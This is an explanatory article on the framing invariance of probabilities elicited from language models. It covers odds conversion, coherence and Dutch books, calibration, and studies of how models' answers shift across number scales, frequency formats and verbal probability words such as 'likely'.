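# Framing invariance of probabilities elicited from language models

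## What it means for a probability not to depend on how it is asked for

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next piece of text is. People now use these models to forecast events, asking for the probability of an election result, a merger or a change in next week's share prices. Framing invariance means that equivalent ways of asking yield the same probability after conversion to a common scale. Without it, an answer of "62%" depends on both the event and the wording of the question, and the user can't separate the two.

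A forecaster who gives an incumbent a 0.62 probability of winning an election can state it as 62%, as decimal odds of 1.61, as American odds of about −163, as a price of 62 cents for a contract that pays one dollar if the incumbent wins, or with the word "likely". The first four are the same number in different units. "Likely" is a verbal hedge, a word that expresses uncertainty without a number. No formula turns it into 0.62, and it would suit 0.7 about as well.

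### Odds and prices as probabilities

The conversion formulas all come from the same question: at what probability does the bet break even on average? Decimal odds *d* are the total that a winning bettor gets back per dollar staked, stake included. The bet breaks even when *p* × *d* = 1, so

*p* = 1/*d*.

American odds come with a sign. A positive figure *A* is the profit on a stake of $100, and the break-even condition *pA* = 100(1 − *p*) gives

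*p* = 100/(*A* + 100).

A negative figure is the stake a bettor must put up to win $100. Then 100*p* = |*A*|(1 − *p*), and

*p* = |*A*|/(|*A*| + 100).

Odds of −163 give a probability of 163/263, or 0.62, and the incumbent's defeat, at 0.38, has fair odds of about +163. If a contract pays one dollar when the event happens, its break-even price in dollars is *p*, so no algebra is needed. Prediction markets, where people trade such contracts, rely on reading the price as a probability. A probability obtained by any of these conversions is called the implied probability.

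Rounding the odds leaves small gaps when they are converted to probabilities (1.61 converts to 0.621), so a comparison between the two formats should not require exact equality. Bookmakers also build in a margin. Decimal odds of 1.91 on each side of a coin toss imply a probability of 0.524 for each side, or about 1.05 in total. A model trained on betting pages might reproduce that margin when prompted for "odds", and the excess would then reflect bookmaking customs rather than the model's forecast. The elicitation, which covers the question, the answer format and how the answer is read, should therefore specify fair odds, meaning odds without a margin.

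### Formats, wordings and logical relations

A forecaster should, at a minimum, give equivalent answers across formats. Only the unit changes, so we can use the formulas above to check whether two answers match.

"Will the incumbent win?" and "Will the incumbent be re-elected?" have the same answer in every possible outcome, so they should get the same probability, but the forecaster has to recognize that they are the same question. The experimenter also has to check that each paraphrase preserves the meaning, because a careless one can change a deadline or a condition, and a different probability is then correct.

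Most demanding is agreement between questions about different events that logic ties together. The main relations are these, with *A* and *B* standing for events:

| Relation | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Complement (the event that *A* does not happen) | P(*A*) + P(not *A*) = 1 | 62% that the incumbent wins, 45% that the incumbent does not |
| Partition (outcomes of which exactly one must happen) | The probabilities sum to 1 | 50%, 40% and 30% for the only three candidates |
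| Conjunction | P(*A* and *B*) is no larger than P(*A*) or P(*B*), and no smaller than P(*A*) + P(*B*) − 1 | 62% for *A*, 70% for *A* and *B* together |
| Conditional | P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) = P(*A* and *B*) | 50% for *A*, 40% for *B* given *A*, 35% for both |

Coherence is the general condition behind the table. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, define a set of stated probabilities as coherent when a single probability distribution yields all of them. In their example about tomorrow's weather, the probabilities of "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the probability of "rainy". Some violations are harder to spot because they involve an event that nobody asked about. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to warm, 60% to rainy and 20% to warm and rainy. No two of these numbers conflict, but together they imply a probability of 70 +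 60 − 20 = 110% for "warm or rainy".

Asking about an event's complement tests both logic and framing. The probability of a win can be found by asking for the probability of a defeat and subtracting it from 1, so a model that gives 62% for a win and 45% for a defeat is logically inconsistent, and its answer also depends on which outcome the question names.

### De Finetti's theorem and the sure loss

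The classic argument that probabilities should add up comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who in 1937 treated them as prices for bets. In the standard form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the buyer of a bet with stake *S* and betting quotient *q* pays *qS* and receives *S* if the statement turns out true. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each at the forecaster's own stated probabilities, that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. By de Finetti's theorem, as stated in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book against them exists.

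The simplest case needs two outcomes. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a model that gives both the Democratic and the Republican party a 60% chance of winning the US presidency. Someone sells the forecaster a one-dollar contract on each party at the forecaster's own price of 60 cents:

| | Democrat wins | Republican wins |
|---|---|---|
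| Democratic contract, bought for $0.60 | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
| Republican contract, bought for $0.60 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Total | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The forecaster has paid $1.20 for two contracts that together return $1, or nothing if a third party wins. Neither purchase was bad by the forecaster's own numbers, because at 60% the expected profit on each contract is 0.6 × $0.40 − 0.4 × $0.60, which is zero. If the answers had been 40% and 40%, with no third party in the race, the trader would have bought both contracts from the forecaster for 80 cents and collected the dollar.

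The "only if" half, that coherent prices are safe, has a short proof. If all the prices come from one distribution, every bet at those prices has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, as does any combination of them. A combination with zero expected profit cannot lose money in every possible outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this converse to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955.

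Researchers use the theorem here to prove that certain numbers contradict each other, and they measure how badly by the size of the guaranteed loss (the arbitrage profit). This use doesn't depend on how much the theorem establishes about rationality, which philosophers have debated for decades. Nor does it matter that a forecaster can decline to bet, that a trader who took the wrong side of each contract would give the incoherent forecaster a sure gain, or that language models in these experiments have no money at stake. Andrews and Sarkar call coherence a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to anything a model believes. A Dutch book against a model's answers doesn't settle whether the model has credences (degrees of belief expressed as probabilities).

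### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherence is easy to confuse with calibration and accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events it puts at 70% happen. Accuracy is how close the stated probabilities are to what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, where lower is better.

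A forecaster can have any one of these without the other two. For example, suppose three forecasters each answer six questions about each of many three-candidate elections. The questions ask whether each candidate will win and whether each will fail to win. In every election, three of the six events happen, one win and two failures to win.

| Forecaster | Total over the three candidates | Calibration | Brier score |
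|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 100% to a candidate who always loses, 0% to the rest | 100%, coherent | Poor: a third of the "certain" events happen | 0.67 |
| Gives 50% to every question | 150%, incoherent | Perfect: half of the events happen | 0.25 |
| Gives 90% to the eventual winner, 10% to each loser, and the complements to match | 110%, incoherent | Off: every event at 90% happens and none at 10% | 0.01 |

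The dogmatist at the top is similar to one that Andrews and Sarkar describe, who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Such a forecaster gives coherent answers to any set of questions, but most of those answers are useless.

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes both the negation check and the paraphrase check, since 50% and 50% sum to 1 and 50% equals 50%. It fails only when someone asks about all three candidates, where its answers sum to 150%, or about a conditional, where 50% × 50% is 25% but its stated answer for the conjunction is still 50%. Passing a couple of checks is therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out its answers, because a model that answers near 50% whenever a question is hard will score just as well.

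Calibration has the weakness that it depends on the question set as well as the forecaster. The 50% forecaster is perfectly calibrated on all six questions, but on the three "will this candidate win?" questions alone, only a third of the events happen and it is 17 points off. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) makes the same point more generally. If a model always reports its own average accuracy, its calibration error is exactly zero, but the user learns nothing about any particular answer. Coherence also depends on which questions one asks, but unlike the other two, it can be checked without waiting for the outcomes.

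### Reading a probability from a model

There are several ways to get a number out of a language model, and they do not measure the same thing.

The simplest way to elicit a probability is to have the model write one, such as "62%", which is called a verbalized probability. This works with any model that accepts text. However, it presupposes accurate introspection, as Matta and colleagues put it, and the numbers tend to cluster at a few values near the top of the scale.

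To get a token probability, the experimenter asks the model whether a statement is true and, instead of having it write an answer, reads the probabilities it computed for "yes" and "no" as the next piece of text. The usual formula for the token probability is P(yes)/(P(yes) + P(no)). If "yes" has probability 0.45, "no" has 0.30 and other continuations share the rest, the result is 0.60. Some commercial models do not expose these probabilities.

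Another way to estimate a probability is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. If 10 of 16 sampled answers name the incumbent, the estimate is 62.5%, and with 16 samples it can change only in steps of about 6 points. This method relies on a strong assumption, which Matta and colleagues call sampling faithfulness, that the spread of the model's answers matches its uncertainty about the world. The assumption is not guaranteed to hold, because the spread comes from the random selection of text. A model could state a probability well short of certainty and still give the same answer in every sample.

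Whether a model's written confidences or its sample shares look more consistent can depend on which rule is checked. Matta and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on its confidence in its own answers to factual questions. They measured confidence both as a number the model wrote and as the share of repeated samples that gave the same answer. One check used questions that take two steps to answer. Getting the whole question right requires getting the second step right, so confidence in the whole should never exceed confidence in the second step once the model has the answer to the first. Sample shares broke this rule on 31.0% of questions and written numbers on only 4.9%, but nearly all the written numbers were close to 100%, which left little room for one to exceed another. A second check was whether confidences across the distinct answers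 to one question sum to 1. The totals of the written confidences missed 1 by about 5 on average, while sample shares sum to 1 by construction.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, found a similar split inside a smaller Qwen model. The answer the model was most likely to generate matched the one it gave the highest token probability of being correct on only 592 of 1,000 trivia questions. A claim about whether a model is coherent has to specify how its probabilities were measured.

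### Separate sessions

Experimenters put related questions to a model in separate sessions so that no answer can influence another. A model that has just written 62% for a win will write 38% for a defeat by subtraction, so the match doesn't show that its answers would be consistent if the questions were asked separately. Wang and Stengel-Eskin make this argument against listing all candidate answers in one prompt, where a model can satisfy the rules of probability "via simple arithmetic". Andrews and Sarkar measured the effect with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They found clear incoherence when they asked about fourteen linked stock-market events one at a time. When they put all fourteen in one query, the incoherence fell nearly to zero, about the level that rounding alone would produce. Separate sessions also resemble ordinary use, in which different people ask related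 questions without seeing each other's answers.

A reasonable objection to comparing answers from separate sessions is that the sessions do not contain quite the same information, since the model also reads the question. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of an obscure person for whom a model puts 60% on a birth year of 1980 and, asked separately, 60% on 1990. They allow that this may not be strictly irrational, because the mention of a year could count as a hint that the year is right. It often is a hint in conversation, but in an experiment it carries no information, because the experimenter would have typed the other year just as readily. Even if the hint explains the contradiction, a user who has both answers is still left with probabilities that add up to 120% for two mutually exclusive years.

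### Repeats of the identical question

Models can also give different answers to the same question in the same wording, because their text is usually sampled partly at random. This noise can be mistaken for a framing effect. Suppose each answer varies independently around a stable value with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The sum of the answers for an event and its complement then has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so it would differ from 100% on nearly every pair even if the model had no framing effect. To control for this, researchers can ask the identical question several times, measure how much the answers vary, and count only the disagreement beyond that as framing.

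*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of framing on advice with the variation between repeats of the same prompt. Three models were given 32 risky decisions, with the odds stated either as a chance of success or as the matching chance of failure, and asked to recommend yes, no or uncertain. Each version was run three times. Repeats of the same version disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons, while success and failure versions disagreed in 34.32%. Most of the disagreement between the two versions therefore came from the framing, but a study without repeats would have attributed all of it to framing. The models gave advice rather than probabilities, so these figures do not carry over directly to forecasts. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports the same pattern for factual questions. On one benchmark, a small Qwen model's answers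 differed in correctness in 6.6% of comparisons between repeated samples and 17.2% of comparisons between different wordings.

The control is still needed when the randomness is switched off. In the same work, repeated runs that always took the most probable next piece of text still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of sensitivity to prompts, used one run per prompt, so it presents its estimate of the prompt effect as an upper bound that includes any remaining run-to-run variation.

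Even when a stability figure is high, answers can vary enough between repeats to produce the spurious failures described above. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model produced each of 6,075 forecasts three times from identical input, and roughly 96% of the variance lay between survey observations, not between repeats. If probability forecasts had an overall standard deviation of 25 points, the remaining 4% of the variance would still mean a standard deviation of 5 points between repeated answers to the same input.

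Some models give almost the same answers every time they are asked, but those answers can still contradict each other. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock-market experiment, 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across five passes, and averaging the passes before checking them reduced the incoherence only modestly.

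## Percentages, other number scales and betting odds

Changing the number scale changes neither the question nor the event, so this should be the easiest test of framing invariance to pass. A forecaster who says 75 on a scale from 0 to 100 should say 15 on a scale from 0 to 20. Experiments with whole-number scales show that language models often fail even this test. Comparable experiments with betting odds do not seem to exist.

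### Favourite numbers between 0 and 100

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models from Meta and two Qwen3 models. The questions came from three standard sets: 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, 1,319 mathematics problems from GSM8K, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each prompt asked for a whole number and explained that the bottom of the scale meant no confidence and the top meant absolute certainty.

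On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model used only 15 to 28 different values out of a possible 101. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its answers, and 88.7% to 96.5% of answers were multiples of five. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions, but was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 answered 95 most often, and was right 85% of the time when it did. These values look more like defaults than separate judgments about each question.

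A model that defaults to 95, like one that always answers 50%, can look more consistent than it is, because most paraphrases will get the same number. Clustering also makes calibration hard to measure. The common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. For the same GPT-5.2 answers on MMLU, it was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers.

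### Answers on other scales

To compare scales, Dai and Wang convert each confidence rating *c*, on a scale from *l* to *u*, to its relative position (*c* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). They then use meta-d′, a statistic from signal detection theory, to measure how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people tell a signal from noise.

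The calculation starts from a threshold, either 0.9 or 0.95, above which an answer counts as confident. Let *H* be the share of right answers that were confident and *F* the share of wrong answers that were confident. Then

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones are confident, meta-d′ is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. If the two shares are equal, it is zero and the confidence is no help in spotting errors. Unlike calibration error, the statistic is meant to ignore a general tendency to be too sure or not sure enough.

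Dai and Wang also divide meta-d′ by d′ to get what they call metacognitive efficiency. Usually, d′ measures performance on the task itself, but they compute both quantities from the confidence ratings, and their d′ uses the model's own decision threshold instead of a fixed one. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing scales than as an absolute measure.

| Model | Most frequent answer on 0–100 | Share of answers | Correct when giving it | Efficiency, 0–100 | Efficiency, 0–20 | Efficiency, 60–100 |
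|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

Converting the answers to relative positions undoes the change of scale, so a model that rescaled its answers perfectly would have the same efficiency in all three columns, apart from rounding. But every model did better on 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100, as did a seventh, older model, Llama 3 8B. Dai and Wang also tried maximums of 5, 10 and 50. Of the five scales, 0 to 5 was the worst for every model, which is less surprising, since each of its steps equals 20 points on the 0 to 100 scale. The advantage of 0 to 20 stayed the same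 size when Dai and Wang repeated the comparison on two models with random sampling.

GPT-5.2's answers on MMLU show the failure to rescale more directly. On the scale from 0 to 100, 40.8% of them were 95, which corresponds to 19 on the scale from 0 to 20. Because 19 is not a multiple of five, at most 59.2% of the answers on the shorter scale could have been multiples of five if the model had rescaled perfectly. The true limit is lower still, because 90, another common answer, should have become 18. The actual share was 61.3%, so some answers changed their relative position because the scale was shorter.

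Raising the lower bound did more damage. A model that answers 95 on a scale from 0 to 100 should answer 98 on a scale from 60 to 100, where 95 is only 87.5% of the way up. Answers near the top can therefore be correct, so the spread of the answers is better evidence. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's answers covered 12.4% of the scale from 0 to 100. On the scale from 60 to 100, that figure would have stayed the same if the model had rescaled perfectly and risen to 31% if it had ignored the new lower bound. Instead it fell to 7.2%, or about three points. For Qwen3-30B, the spread was just over one point.

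The threshold explains part of the fall in efficiency. On the scale from 60 to 100, an answer has to exceed 96 to count as confident at the 0.9 threshold, so a model that keeps writing 95 no longer qualifies. The fall still matters, because a user who converted the answers in the same way would also be misled. A milder change, to a lower bound of 20, had no significant effect on any model.

Models favoured round numbers even on irregular scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, multiples of five made up 71% to 83% of answers, although only about a fifth of the available numbers are multiples of five. The equivalents of 90, 95 and 100 on that scale are 66, 69 and 73, none of which is a multiple of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of answers fell clearly outside the permitted range. Even lowering the maximum from 100 to 97 reduced every model's efficiency by 0.02. When Dai and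 Wang reversed the labels for GPT-5.2, so that the top number meant no confidence, its efficiency on MMLU fell from 0.94 to 0.91.

Their explanation is that models reproduce numbers that are common in training text. At the point where the number appears, two open models gave multiples of five more than 92% of the probability on the five most likely next tokens. This fits the explanation but adds little support, because the written answer comes from those same probabilities and would match them whatever the cause.

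These experiments show that number scales are not interchangeable for models, but the size of the effect on a single answer is unknown because Dai and Wang compare scores over whole question sets, not the change on each question. The models were also rating their own answers, most of which were right, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would rescale a 20% forecast.

The recommendation to use a 0 to 20 scale may not carry over to forecasting either. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared scales on questions whose correct probability can be calculated. Scales with a smaller maximum made models much less likely to repeat a percentage from the question but increased the average error. A scale can make confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones and still make the numbers less accurate.

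### Frequencies out of 100

A question can also ask for a probability as the number of times the event would happen in a set of similar cases. "In how many of 100 similar cases would the incumbent win?" has the same answer as a request for a percentage if the forecaster takes "similar" to mean having the same chance of a win. The wording may still lead a model to think about past frequencies instead of the details of this election.

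In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 37 prompts, including a frequency-based one, with a plain request for a percentage. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved after the models' training data ended. The frequency prompt lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.7% and improved the Brier score by 0.014, the largest improvement of any prompt. That improvement would be statistically significant on its own, but it was not significant after correction for the number of prompts, which is needed because testing 37 prompts will produce some such results by chance. A warning about round numbers worsened the score by 0.011, which was not significant either.

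This is only indirect evidence about framing invariance. Two prompts can have the same average accuracy but give different forecasts on most questions, if the gains and losses in accuracy cancel out. Likewise, the 2.6-point shift in the average forecast could be the net result of larger shifts in both directions on individual questions.

Frequencies can also appear in the information given to the model. Jhang wrote problems about the probability of a condition after a positive test, with the inputs stated either as probabilities or as counts out of 10,000. People tend to do better with counts. The models' answers were nearly correct with both versions, which left little room for a difference. However, these problems are arithmetic, unlike election forecasts, which have no formula.

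### One estimate or five

A model can also give several candidate probabilities, each with a weight for how likely it is to be right, which the experimenter then averages. The weighted average should equal the model's single answer, for the same reason that a 50% chance of a coin being fair and a 50% chance of it being two-headed give a 75% chance of heads. In one of Jhang's examples, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read a description of a keen birdwatcher and judged how likely he was to be a truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. It said 2% when asked for a single estimate, and when asked for five it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, whose weighted average was 1.925%.

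Such close agreement is not typical. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested both formats on image captions paired with statements that might be true of the scene. A model first judged how likely each statement was, then judged it again in separate calls with an extra sentence that made it more or less likely. The study covered 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings.

In all 15 models, asking for five weighted estimates reduced the share of answers that were at most 5% or at least 95%. The share dropped from 29.6% to 4.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 25.2% to 14.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. That could help correct overconfident models. However, the small models also responded less to the extra sentence. With single answers, it moved Qwen3's probability by an average of 18.6 points in the expected direction. With five estimates, it moved the weighted average by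 only 10.7 points. The movement fell by about two thirds for OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter open model, but by only 2.5 points, from 25.3, for GPT-6.1 Sol. The captions come with no correct probabilities, so the experiment cannot show which format was more accurate.

Averaging explains part of the disagreement. No estimate can be above 100%, so any spread among estimates near that limit pulls their average down. This matters most when the answer should be 100%. In the later study, Jhang told models that an outcome had happened and then asked how probable it was. With five estimates instead of one, GPT-OSS-120B's average shortfall from 100% grew by 10.7 points. But Claude Sonnet 5.5's shrank by 4.2 points, so averaging can't be the whole explanation.

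Asking a model for weights seems to change its estimates. In a further experiment, Jhang compared a prompt that asked for weighted candidates with one that asked for unweighted candidates. Asking for weights raised the average error on probability calculations by 2.75 points. Using or ignoring the weights when averaging the candidates from a single response changed the error by only about 0.05 points, so nearly all of the increase came from the request for weights.

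### What a test of betting odds would need

No one seems to have published an experiment in which a language model answers the same questions in percentages, decimal odds and American odds. The scale experiments can't show how models would handle odds, because going from 0–100 to 0–20 only divides every answer by five, whereas decimal odds are the reciprocal of a probability and American odds change formula at even chances. Odds also involve betting customs that a confidence scale lacks. Models could be more or less consistent with odds than with irregular scales.

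A test would first have to separate conversion mistakes from changes of forecast. Suppose a model gives the incumbent 62% in one session and odds of +163 in another. Those odds imply 38%, but the model most likely got the sign wrong, since −163 would imply 62%. To catch such mistakes, the experimenter can give the model a probability to convert to odds, and then odds to convert to a probability. If the model converts 62% correctly but gives the incumbent odds of +110 when asked for a forecast, which imply 47.6%, poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain the difference.

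If a model asked for odds works out a percentage in its written reasoning and then converts it, agreement between the formats shows mainly that it can do the conversion. That is enough for a user who only wants consistent numbers, but it doesn't show that the model would give the same forecast if it answered in odds directly. Running the test with and without written reasoning would show whether the agreement depends on it.

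Rounding is the next problem, because a small change in the odds can mean very different changes in probability.

| Probability | Decimal odds, to two places | Probability implied by the rounded decimal odds | American odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.00 | 5.0% | +1900 |
| 10% | 10.00 | 10.0% | +900 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 50.0% | +100 |
| 90% | 1.11 | 90.1% | −900 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 95.2% | −1900 |
| 99% | 1.01 | 99.0% | −9900 |
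| 99.9% | 1.00 | 100.0% | −99900 |

With decimal odds to one place, moving from 1.1 to 1.2 lowers the implied probability from 90.9% to 83.3%, while moving from 10.0 to 10.1 lowers it by only about 0.1 percentage points. American odds are instead finely spaced near certainty, with 1,000 units between 90% and 95% and 8,000 between 95% and 99%. A model that tends to give round numbers would probably answer −1000 or −2000 instead of −900 or −1900, and those convert to 90.9% and 95.2% instead of 90% and 95%. A fair comparison would treat each answer as the range of probabilities that could have been rounded to it and count a disagreement only when the ranges for two formats do not overlap.

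The experimenter should also convert each answer to a probability before averaging repeats. Decimal odds of 2 and 10 imply probabilities of 50% and 10%, which average 30%, but the odds themselves average 6, which implies 16.7%. Averaging American odds can produce an invalid value, since −110 and +110 average to zero.

The bookmaker's margin can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. At the common odds of −110 on each side, two evenly matched teams each have an implied probability of 52.4%. A model that copies this custom when asked for odds would appear to raise its forecast by 2.4 points and to violate the complement rule, even if its underlying forecast is 50% for each team.

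Asking for fair odds should help, but the model may still include a bookmaker's margin. The experimenter can check by asking for odds on each side in separate sessions and adding the implied probabilities. If the total exceeds 100% only when the model answers in odds, and by about as much as bookmakers charge, the margin is a plausible cause. Dividing each implied probability by the total then removes it, so two sides at 52.4% each become 50%. The results should still include the uncorrected figures, because anyone who uses the model's odds without the correction will have the same error.

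### A survey that changed percentages to "1 in X"

A survey of people gives an idea of how much a new format could change answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 80 experts estimated risks to humanity. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and 2% that AI would cause its extinction.

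In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". This format is close to decimal odds, because a 1-in-20 chance has fair decimal odds of 20. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The first is 750,000 times smaller than 5%, and the second is 600,000 times smaller than 2%.

The difference in answers can't be attributed to the change of format alone, because respondents saw ten examples of probabilities before answering the second version. These included a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes a US president, and they may have suggested that very large values of X were expected. To separate the two influences, a survey would have to show the same examples to people answering in percentages, with lightning at about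 0.0003%, and also test the "1 in X" format with no examples or with more ordinary ones, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's own participants, which the survey did not test, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

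It also does not settle which format gives better answers. Morris (2023), writing with the institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, says that people often ignore very unlikely events but overweight them once asked to think about them. The institute planned to check whether skilled forecasters could give consistent estimates of such events, and to test their accuracy in simulated worlds where the right answer is known.

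The same design would suit language models, with the format and the examples varied separately. The percentage version would have to allow decimals, because a model limited to whole percentages could not report a chance between 0% and 1%, such as 1 in 15 million.

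## Words such as "likely" compared with numbers

No formula converts "likely" into a percentage, so testing words for framing invariance is harder than testing number scales. Researchers have instead tested what number a model assigns to a word, which word it uses to express its own confidence, and whether the word and the percentage it gives for the same question agree. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

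### What the words mean to people

Even for people, probability words do not match numbers exactly. In a 2015 survey by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider, 123 people assigned percentages to a list of phrases. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) lists the medians, which are 70% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely". If a forecaster calls the incumbent's win likely and defeat unlikely, a reader who converts both words using these medians gets a total of 90%. "Probable" and "improbable" total only 80%. Respondents also differed, with a spread of about 11 points for "likely" and 15 for "unlikely".

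The survey respondents were not making a mistake, because English does not define "unlikely" as the complement of "likely". Many people would call something unlikely only if its chance were below 30%. Probabilities converted from words can therefore break the complement rule even when the underlying beliefs obey it, so a fair test has to compare a model with human usage as well as with the rules of probability.

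Early models handled these words poorly. Sileo and Moens found that GPT-2 did no better than chance at choosing between a fitting phrase and one at least 40 points off. By 2024 the gaps were smaller but still common. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found that GPT-4's numbers differed significantly from the survey's for 12 of 17 phrases. The medians for "likely" differed by 15 points. Switching from English to Chinese moved GPT-4's median for "we doubt" by 40 points. Translation may explain that shift, since the usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

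### The number a model gives a word

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* They tested 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eleven expressions. Eight form pairs of opposites: "likely" and "unlikely", "probable" and "improbable", "very likely" and "very unlikely", and "certain" and "impossible". The other three are "possible", "even chance" and "almost certain". In the basic version, a model had to give a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance of "the event described by the word", with no event named. Another version also asked for a short explanation. Each model answered each version ten times per word. For the human benchmark, they used averages that Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz compiled in 1990 from 20 earlier studies.

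On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people. They gave almost exactly 0%, 50% and 100% for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The human average combines two readings of "possible", since some people take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

For most other words, the models' numbers were somewhat higher than the human ones. This brings pairs of opposites closer to 100:

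| Pair | Human total | Average model total | Standard deviation across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| impossible + certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.2 |
| very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 2.9 |
| improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 | 6.9 |
| unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

The models look more coherent than people here, but a reader who uses the words in the ordinary way will misread the models more than they would misread people. The upward shift was about 2 points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable". Petridis and colleagues treat this difference as suggestive because it was only borderline statistically significant.

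Asking for an explanation made most models' answers more stable across repeats, but the models disagreed with each other more and the upward shift remained. It also led to some strange errors. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes put "impossible" near zero, sometimes at 50, and at least once at 90 after reversing the scale. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a 1 because it had estimated how often the prompt's text would occur in ordinary writing. The requested format put the number before the explanation, so some explanations may have come too late to affect it.

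Petridis and colleagues obtained all of these results with a single wording of the instructions, so part of the upward shift could come from that wording.

### From a number to a word and back

Petridis and colleagues also tested how well models convert numbers into words and back. They drew numbers at random between 0 and 100 and asked each model to describe each one in a word or short phrase. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked what number it stood for. The error is the distance between the original number and the model's answer. They ran 150 trials per model, five for each of 30 draws.

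Some error is unavoidable because there are fewer words than numbers. Suppose a model uses *k* values, spaced as well as possible, so that each covers a stretch of 100/*k* points and sits in the middle of it. A number drawn at random is then a quarter of that stretch away from its value on average, so

smallest average error = 25/*k*.

With eleven words, that is 2.3 points, and no number is off by more than about 4.5.

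The values people assign to real probability words are unevenly spaced. The survey has medians for close equivalents of ten of the eleven expressions, and the 1990 average for "possible" supplies the other. The values are 0, 5, 10, 20, 37, 50, 70, 70, 90, 95 and 100. "Likely" and "probable" are both 70, so the eleven words have only ten distinct values. If a forecaster always picks the nearest word and a reader converts it back perfectly, the average error is 3.6 points, and a forecast of 60% or 80% is off by 10. The incumbent's 62% chance of winning becomes "likely" and is read as 70%, while the 38% chance of defeat becomes "possible" and is read as 37%. The two probabilities now add up to 107%, even though the forecaster's original probabilities were coherent and both people used the words correctly.

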